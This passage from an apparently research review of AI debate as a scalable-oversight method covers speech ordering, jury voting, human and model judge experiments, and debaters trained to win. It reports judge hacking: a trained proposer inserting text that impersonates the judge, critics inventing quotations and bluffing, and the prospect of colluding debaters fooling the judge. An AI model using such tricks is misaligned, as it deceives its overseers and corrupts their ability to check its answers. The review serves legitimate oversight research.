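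In a simultaneous debate, neither speech in a round responds to the other, so researchers can swap their order without generating anything new. In a sequential debate, the second speech answers the first, so researchers have to rerun the whole debate with the speakers reversed. In a proposer-critic debate, the answer always comes before the criticism, so the order can't be swapped, and the only safeguard is to count errors on right and wrong answers separately.

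Neither remedy deals with how a debater presents its case. In a study of 369 people, Liu and colleagues found that presentation style alone moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, even though both sides had the same evidence and a turn for rebuttal.

### When a further round is worth its cost

An extra round corrects some wrong verdicts and overturns some right ones. Let w be the dishonest win rate before the round, c the share of wrong verdicts that the round corrects, and d the share of right verdicts that it overturns. The round helps only if:

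w × c > (1 − w) × d

Khan and colleagues' model judges gave wrong verdicts 24% of the time. An extra round that corrected one in ten of those verdicts would improve accuracy only if it overturned fewer than 3.2% of the right ones. For their human judges, who were wrong 12% of the time, the limit would be 1.4%. An extra round therefore has to be more reliable to be worth adding to a more accurate protocol.

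The judging errors that Khan and colleagues catalogued give a rough idea of how much an extra round could help human judges. In 26% of the debates these judges got wrong, the honest debater had not responded adequately to the opponent. Those cases make up about 3% of all debates, so an extra round that fixed every one would raise accuracy by about three percentage points. But in 25% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence, and in 9% the debate was hard to follow. Longer transcripts would probably make both problems more common.

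Differences in the judges' access to evidence help reconcile the null and positive results. Parrish and colleagues' judges could open the story and had excerpts for both answers, and they were right about three quarters of the time without reading any arguments. Khan and colleagues' judges had no story, so they learned a great deal from even the opening speeches. That study's good results with a single round also suggest that a lack of replies was not the main reason arguments failed in the single-turn study. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see everything, but the successful critics pointed out errors the judges had missed.

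In each setting, a speech helped when it gave the judge something new to check, such as a decisive quotation or an input that broke a program. Rebuttals usually repeated or defended earlier material. The first critique is therefore worth including when the critic is better than the judge and the judge will check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues advise testing both conditions on a small set of answers with known labels. If either condition fails, further rounds are unlikely to help.

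A second reply is worth adding in fewer cases, such as when an important claim is still unanswered and the honest debater has unused evidence. Human judges who tend to stop too soon may also need one, as the errors in Michael and colleagues' study suggest. A second reply may also be worth adding during training, where Kenton and colleagues found that an added round made up for a weaker judge. For untrained model debaters, a better search for the first quotation or counterexample is likely to help more than a fourth round of argument.

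## Several judges

A panel has several judges evaluate the same debate, so a dishonest debater that fools one judge still has to fool most of the others.

### When a majority beats one judge

Suppose three judges each pick the true answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right in 34.3% of debates (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and the dishonest win rate falls from 30% to 21.6%. With seven such judges, the majority would be right 87.4% of the time.

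If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Real panels fall somewhere between this case and full independence. If three judges reach one shared verdict in half of the debates and independent verdicts in the other half, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If independent judges are each right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three judges and 29.0% with seven. Judges can be wrong this often when a falsehood matches what most people already believe.

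This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. According to *when consensus acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, the standard theory assumes that the judges' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Debate judges fit that assumption poorly because they all read the same transcript. If honest debaters fail to quote the best line, as they often did in Khan and colleagues' study, a second judge won't see it either. A panel is more likely to help when one judge has misread the debate or missed evidence in it.

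### How shared errors limit a jury

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to:

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

When the variance is low, the share of judges who are wrong stays close to ε from case to case, so if ε is below one half, the majority is nearly always right. With ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With ρ = 0.5, three judges have 67% of the variance of one judge and seven have 57%, and the variance never falls below 50% however many judges are added.

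Laddha and colleagues tested juries of small language models on a simpler task than judging a debate. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and a model's solution, and ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best of 16 judges. The best jury was right on 89.61% of 64,824 solutions, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and the worst jury scored 88.82%.

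If the members of the best jury had made unrelated errors, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time, so most of their mistakes must have been shared. Some of these may have been errors in the automatic marking, which Laddha and colleagues say could misread unusual number formats. Two of the three members also belonged to the same model family, Microsoft's Phi-4.

Letting the judges argue did not help either. In another test, three judges gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. No group did better than its strongest member working alone, and the groups built from different models lost at least 3.3 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can win over a judge who had been right, because a yes-or-no verdict gives the other judges little to examine.

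*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that weaker judges with large scoring biases make a jury less accurate when every judge's score counts equally. Its method, which uses training data to choose and weight the judges separately for each item, did better than fixed juries. Using it in debate would require past verdicts with known answers, which are hard to get for questions that nobody can check.

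### Four ways to combine verdicts

Suppose three judges have read the debate about whether Ilse Brandt deserted her post. Two say yes, with confidence 45 and 40 out of 100. The third remembers that the harbourmaster sent her home and says no, with confidence 95.

If two judges vote yes and one votes no, yes wins under majority voting. Confidence-weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence, so no wins if its judge has a confidence of 95 and the other two have confidences that add up to 85. This method works only if confident judges are right more often than hesitant ones. If the dishonest debater thoroughly convinces one judge, that judge can outvote two doubtful judges who are right.

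In open deliberation, the judges discuss the debate and then give separate final verdicts. The third judge can point the others to the harbourmaster's order, which voting alone doesn't allow. Forced consensus also requires them to agree on one answer. The other two may accept the evidence, or the third may give in so that the panel can finish.

When a panel rules on a single answer, as in a proposer-critic debate, designers can also require more than a bare majority to approve it. *when consensus acquits* cites a precedent in the Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, which requires a majority of one to acquit but a majority of two to convict. If three independent judges each approve 30% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, majority approval lets through 21.6% of the wrong answers and unanimous approval only 2.7%. But unanimity also rejects about two thirds of the right answers, compared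 with 21.6% under a majority rule.

### Juries against judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues (2026) expect debaters in training to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk.

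Suppose one judge favours long speeches, another favours speeches that name experts, and a third favours whichever answer comes first. A debater who exploits only one of these weaknesses gains one vote and still loses. Against three copies of the same judge, the same debater would gain all three votes. Polling one model repeatedly has the same drawback, because it averages out random slips but leaves systematic errors in place.

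A jury is only a partial defence, because training a debater against one rewards any trick that wins a majority of the votes. The debater would then learn to exploit weaknesses that most of the judges share. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could find, as well as on average. They also predict that a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias.

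### Single human judges in the study by Carro and colleagues

Carro and colleagues tested all four rules on debates, using people and language models. Their ten topics include supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Each topic has a general claim, such as that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, its false opposite, and ten narrower pairs of statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the government paid for research into them and later decided they were not viable. A person who believes that supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to prefer the false statement.

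The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Each person read only one debate or consultancy. They stated their general belief, chose one of the two narrower statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of argument and answered again. When one general belief was too common, the researchers randomly dropped some responses to bring the two groups closer to equal size.

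| Human judges | Sample | Right before (%) | Right after argument (%) | Right after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| One judge, debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| One judge, debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Majority of three | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
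| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| One person with two models | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

Debate raised single judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, while consultancy did not raise it. The published percentages imply that 54 of the 92 debate judges were wrong beforehand, and that 19 of them (35%) switched to the true statement. Only 4 of the 38 who had been right (11%) switched away from it. With a lone consultant, judges switched at about the same rate whether they had been wrong (41%) or right (44%).

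An exact test on 19 changes towards the truth and 4 away from it gives a p-value of about 0.003. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, which makes some low p-values likely by chance. They adjusted for this and reported 0.028, so the improvement is still significant.

The final accuracy is much less impressive. With 92 judges, a score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing after the debate. They had also started ten points below the consultancy group. The two groups finished only nine points apart, a gap that could be due to chance with samples of this size.

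The false statement won more often among judges who already held a false general belief. It won 56% of the time among the 45 people with a false belief and 30% among the 47 with a true one. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% in the first group and from 61.7% to 70.2% in the second, but neither rise was significant on its own.

Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. In the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75.

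In another test, judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related questions, but the improvement was not significant.

### Human panels

Carro and colleagues calculated the voting figures by sorting people who had read the same debate in different experiments into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. Sorting the same people differently could have changed the result. Many of them are also counted in the single-judge and discussion figures, so the voting results are not independent evidence that debate works.

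Accuracy rose by 19.4 points under both voting rules between the first and second answers (adjusted p = 0.028 for each). Most of that gain came from the debate. Among individual group members, changes towards the truth exceeded changes away from it by 13 points, leaving about six points for the effect of voting.

In the three experiments from which the groups were drawn, 190 of 324 people, or 59%, answered correctly after the debate. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% that the groups scored. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of 72 groups, against 45 for majority voting, a difference too small to show that weighting is better.

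Carro and colleagues held the discussion as a separate stage after the debate. Groups of two to four judges talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, though the gain was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.118). The discussion raised the judges' average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 62.2% afterward.

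Accuracy also did not improve significantly when two language models, one prompted with the true general belief and the other with the false one, replaced the other people in the discussion. The human judges' accuracy was 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion.

### Model judges before and after debate

This design was hard to apply to models because they could already answer many of the questions. To give some judges false beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into each model's instructions, which was true for half of the judges and false for the other half. They also tested the models without this prompt. The models made more than 75,000 decisions in total.

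| Judge | No belief prompt: before / after debate (%) | Belief prompt: before / after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 / 78.9 | 52.3 / 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 / 90.4 | 51.5 / 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 / 84.8 | 53.8 / 60.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 / 96.0 | 52.5 / 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 / 91.3 | 50.3 / 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 / 62.8 | 53.1 / 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 / 58.6 | 63.1 / 43.8 |
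| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 / 47.5 | 44.2 / 39.8 |

Without a belief prompt, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B got significantly worse. With belief prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly and Qwen2.5-7B got worse. In consultancy without a belief prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its final accuracy was no higher after a debate than after a consultancy.

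The order of the speeches caused much of the harm to the three small models. Without a belief prompt, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. A panel of copies of the same model would share this bias, so voting would not remove it.

The belief prompts make the other results hard to interpret. They told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective" and not to use its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than weighing the arguments badly. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief the prompt had given it, and its accuracy under a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under a false belief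 rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

### Model panels

Carro and colleagues split each panel two to one or four to three between judges told to hold the true belief and judges told to hold the false one, with either belief in the majority. Panels averaged close to 50% because in half of them most of the judges were told to believe something false. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models, and each judge also had a demographic persona.

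| Rule | Panel | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 copies | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| Majority vote | 7 copies | 52.5 | 56.3 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3 copies | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 7 copies | 63.1 | 62.1 | – |
| Open deliberation | 3 copies | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Open deliberation | 7 copies | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
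| Open deliberation | 3 diverse | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Open deliberation | 7 diverse | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| Forced consensus | 3 copies | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |

No rule significantly raised accuracy above its level before the debate, and seven judges were not significantly better than three under any rule. With three copies and a majority vote, the panel's verdict after the debate mostly matched the belief that most members had received. Panels were right 95.5% of the time when that belief was true and 12.1% when it was false.

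Confidence was a poor guide to correctness for these judges. It was ten points higher when an answer agreed with the belief in the prompt, but only 3.5 points higher when the answer was correct. Judges with a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, so weighting judges by confidence can reduce the influence of those who answered correctly despite that belief.

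When judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion (p = 0.022). Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that could not agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels could not agree, and the net loss was only 19 correct verdicts. Panels that cannot agree might be useful in practice, since developers could send those cases to someone else.

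Pressure to conform was still strong. In panels of three copies with open deliberation, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The judges moved towards the majority view whether it was right or wrong.

Carro and colleagues suggest that false views may even have been more persuasive than true ones. In uniform panels of three with open deliberation, minority judges given the true belief dropped the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. This difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

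Diversity changed the pattern most clearly in panels of seven. Minority judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), but they had lost three points during the debate, so their net gain was only three points.

It is unclear which kind of diversity helped. The diverse panels varied both model and persona, and they were more accurate even before the debate, partly because some of their judges held the prompted belief less firmly. Carro and colleagues did not test independent voting by different models, which would avoid both the pressure to conform and some of the shared errors. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not learn which arguments fooled a particular panel, so the results describe how juries handle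 an average debate, not how they would handle a debater trained against them.

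## Debaters trained to win

In most of the experiments described so far, the debaters were language models that had been prompted but not trained against the judge, so they exploited its weaknesses only by accident. Training a debater on the judge's verdicts amounts to a search for those weaknesses, so a protocol feature that works against a prompted debater may fail against a trained one.

Suppose one in a hundred of a model's drafts contains a trick that makes the judge accept a false answer. If it writes 16 drafts and software keeps the one the judge finds most convincing, the model uses the trick 14.9% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Reinforcement learning raises the rate further, because each win with the trick makes the model more likely to use it in later debates, including debates on other questions. After enough training, the model may use it almost every time.

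Training debaters to win rewards better evidence and clearer reasoning as well as tricks. It helps the honest side if making a good case is easier to learn than fooling the judge, which is more likely when an opponent exposes tricks.

### Picking the most persuasive draft

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection, which keeps the most persuasive of several drafts and so applies mild pressure to win. The model that picked the drafts could not read the story, so it could not favour the truth directly. Even so, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

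Selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers, leaving more room to improve on false ones. A consultant has no opponent to expose misleading arguments, so selection can favour them. In debates, selection also increased the number of verified quotes, which help the honest side more.

GPT-4-Turbo both picked the drafts and judged most of the debates, so the drafts it picked might have been more persuasive only to GPT-4-Turbo. But judges based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also became more accurate with stronger debaters. The gain from selection levelled off after 16 drafts, and the choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than selection did. Much of the trend therefore comes from comparing weaker models with stronger ones, and selecting among a few drafts doesn't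 show what a model would learn from thousands of debates.

### Early training on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also describes an early attempt at such training, using the same single-turn debates on hidden passages. Each argument received a zero-sum reward, equal to the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the other answer. Training made the debater more persuasive, and best-of-N selection made it more persuasive still.

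Radhakrishnan also trained the judge using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. For comparison, he trained a "blind" judge that was given only the questions and answers. He then tested both on 500 new questions.

| Training steps | Judge reading the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

With training, the judge's gain from reading the arguments grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. These scores average over debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects a better judge rather than better debaters. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. Training the judge requires questions with known answers, but debate is meant to work without them. He proposed training a judge where answers are known, then freezing it and training debaters on a new task.

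The NYU Alignment Research Group next tested 16 debaters, built from four models at four levels of selection, with the same judge. The judge did better with more skilled debaters, but it also did better with more skilled consultants when it saw arguments for both answers. The debates had only one turn, so debaters could not reply to each other.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, extended this work to two turns. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to persuade a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which they had tuned on human verdicts and then frozen. The tuning mattered because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with 72% of consultants, although half were defending false answers.

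Their method was a version of direct preference optimization, which shifts a model towards the better of two outputs. At each turn of a practice debate, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the software played out the debate from each. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average final confidence in that side. The standard method records only which speech did better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference:

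target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If the speeches earn 0.80 and 0.60, the target is about 80%. If they earn 0.61 and 0.60, it is about 52%, so the model learns very little from a near tie.

Training raised the debater's win rate against the other versions from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. Training also made consultants more convincing, but their judges became no more accurate.

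Arnesen and colleagues tested three forms of consultancy to find out why debate did better than consultancy. Averaged over training, judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Scoring a consultant for each answer separately and averaging the two results gave 72%, and reading both consultants together gave 75%. Debate reached 77%, so letting the debaters see each other's arguments added at most two points. Judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

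The trained debater and consultant nevertheless learned different habits. The debater quoted 96% more words than it had at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Its ranking of the debaters almost matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but its ranking of the consultants was much less similar (0.51). The debater had apparently learned to argue in ways that also convinced other judges, while the consultant had learned what worked on the original one.

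### A strong proposer and a weaker, frozen judge

The tests on hidden stories used assigned answers and fairly weak models. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model to produce its own answers, with a judge that could see everything. The debaters were a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

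The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training the judge was supervising a stronger model.

The format was a proposer-critic debate, with a rebuttal from the proposer in some runs. Both debaters reasoned privately before writing.

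The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes approved the answer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set these rewards.

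### Training with and without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It declared some problems flawed and began inserting comments into its solutions that posed as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted more claims without justification.

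Such tricks generalise easily because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the proposer learned to please the judge faster, and much of that skill carried over to new problems. A model trained on true rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct, generalised less well from the smaller set. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

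With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy reached a higher peak and levelled off near it instead of falling.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True rewards | 77.30% |

Dividing the critic's gain by the gain from true rewards gives the 45% recovery mentioned earlier:

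(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is less certain than the accuracies suggest, because it divides one small difference by another and the true-reward figure comes from a single run. If that run's real peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its estimate, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap. The comparison between the two judge-based methods is firmer because it uses three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

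Peak accuracy also leaves out debate's main practical advantage. The researchers found each run's peak by checking against the correct answers. A developer using debate in practice wouldn't have those answers and could easily train past the peak without knowing it, which does much more harm if accuracy then falls than if it stays level.

Two simpler safeguards without a critic did worse than the plain judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, so that a correct one might expose a wrong one. The proposer learned to fool that judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell further than with the plain judge.

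### An extra rebuttal for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little to debates between untrained models. Kenton and colleagues also found no advantage from a rebuttal with their standard judge, which was already judging well. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

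The order was now clear, with verdicts staying most reliable under a critique and a rebuttal, less so under a critique alone, and least under neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, a proposer trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained under the standard judge with a critique alone.

The transcripts suggest why the extra turn helped. When the proposer could not reply, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused it of misreading the problem, and the weakened judge often believed these claims. With a rebuttal, the proposer could challenge them, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. However, the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its rebuttals.

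Another possible safeguard is software that checks quotations. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so a tool could have matched the critic's quotations against both, as quote tools do with hidden stories. The experiment did not include such a tool, which would have caught the invented quotations but not the other bluffs, such as a false claim that a correct step does not follow.

Even with the rebuttal, the judge's verdicts got worse at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with a critique alone, and they started from a lower level. Kenton and colleagues think the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, because even a poor judge can teach a model something if training doesn't make the judge much worse.

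### Word limits and their cost

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. The judge favoured length, as the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' commentary on their paper.

If the critic always persuades the judge to reject the proposer's solution, right and wrong answers both earn zero, so training can't favour the right ones. An overpowered critic can therefore ruin training even if the judge never accepts a wrong answer.

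The critic also benefits from speaking second, because it can choose the objection that looks most damaging, while the proposer has to write a solution that survives objections it hasn't seen.

The researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of any debater that exceeded the limit. Solutions and private reasoning had no such limit. Training went similarly and reached similar peaks at all three settings. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held steady.

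The limit worked, but it shortens good objections as well as bad ones. A critic can report a dropped minus sign in 50 words, but may need several hundred to explain why a proof fails in one unusual case, especially to a judge who couldn't have found the case alone. The errors that a short critique can't explain are therefore likely to be the subtle ones, where the judge most needs help. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default when developers train debaters without such restrictions, and they call for less blunt ways to balance the game.

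### What the critic learned

In most of these runs, the critic's prompt told it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned almost no reward. Another version of the prompt asked for the strongest case against the solution, and critics trained with either prompt ended up behaving the same way. An instruction to be honest may therefore work on a debater that is only prompted, but lose its effect under training that rewards something else.

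Some of the trained critic's objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. When they deploy the model, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, including the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and consider its job done if the proposer learns to give correct answers. This works for training, but someone who uses the debate itself to decide whether to trust an answer also needs the critic not to talk the judge out of true answers.

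Two further experiments froze the proposer and rewarded the critic according to the correct answers, to separate what the critic knew from what it could communicate. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from. A critic can therefore recognise a falsehood and still be unable to stop it from winning.

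The team also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. The proposer at first followed this instruction, sometimes writing that it was supposed to be wrong, but with training it came to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the normal prompt. A critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same.

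Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a deceptive habit learned in earlier training. The protocol also needs both debaters to try to win. In their commentary, Kenton and colleagues warn that AIs that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and that the method relies on starting with models that don't collude.

### A rival result on easier problems

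Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way at about the same time, and their critic did exploit the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose, but judge hacking worsened, with the critic winning through spurious objections.

These two outcomes can occur together because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a proposer's answers are right, and that the judge at first approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 77% of the time. After the critic learns to attack everything, the judge approves only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are correct about 50% of the time. The gap in approval rates has fallen from 50 percentage points to 25, but right answers still earn more reward than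 wrong ones, so the proposer still has a reason to be right.

In this example, the fall in the false positive rate from 30% to 5% looks like an improvement, but the Matthews correlation drops from 0.48 to 0.27.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an older set of competition problems, and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of them. The judge could also already tell most right solutions from wrong ones. To leave room for improvement, Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the debaters by limiting their reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, which needed no such limit.

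Task difficulty matters because it determines how often a critic has a real error to point out. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that wants to win has to mislead the judge in 95% of debates. If 65% are right, about a third contain real errors, and practice at finding them helps the critic win. A critic with enough room to reason is also better able to find an error before it writes, while a restricted one may have to guess. This explanation fits both results but remains untested, since the studies also differed in their models, judges and training methods.

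The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Kenton and colleagues' critic also hacked the judge when it had no word limit, and it bluffed the weakened judge even with a limit. Their main result shows that a developer can keep such behaviour from ruining the training, even if the behaviour doesn't disappear.

### Whether the critic needs training

The best-of-N experiment by Gould and colleagues, published in 2026 by the research group Arcadia Alignment, raises the question of whether training the critic is worthwhile. The main debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The 28 questions came from three sets, covering programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

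For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They could then calculate the result of any amount of selection without generating more text. If software draws n times at random from N solutions and keeps the best-scoring draw, the chance that it keeps the solution ranked r from the bottom is:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

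With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being chosen if there is a single draw and an 18% chance if there are ten. The team applied the same calculation to critiques, where the critic picks the one that lowers the proposer's score most, so they could increase the pressure on each debater separately.

On programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A single round of criticism reduced judge hacking on programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens instead of a debate worked less well on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

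Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three. Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic, because its estimates became noisier as selection increased. The questions may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic has to train alongside the proposer, after frozen critics did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. Selection and training may differ here because selection starts afresh on each question. It can find a solution that gets past one critique, but it can't discover a trick that works on every problem. Over a long training run, the proposer has time to learn what a frozen critic misses, much as it can with a frozen judge. A critic that keeps training can respond to new tricks, but it may also learn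 tricks of its own.

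## Questions with no evidence the judge can check

Quotations, citations and test cases protect a judge by giving the judge something to check. Some questions offer nothing the judge can check. The evidence may be too hard for the judge to follow, it may support both answers, or there may be no fact that settles the question.

The harbour story could raise all three problems. The judge may be unable to do the tide calculation needed to tell whether the ship could have cleared the sandbank, even with the figures. If two sailors disagree about the captain's signals, the judge has testimony for both answers. Whether Brandt should have stayed because the harbourmaster looked tired is a question about duty, and the story can supply relevant facts but not the answer.

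### Evidence the judge cannot follow

The broadest evidence on the first problem comes from a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used 128 questions from each of nine tests. In three tests, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge and debaters had the same material. Five of these covered subjects including science, school mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, and the sixth had questions that included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models judged.

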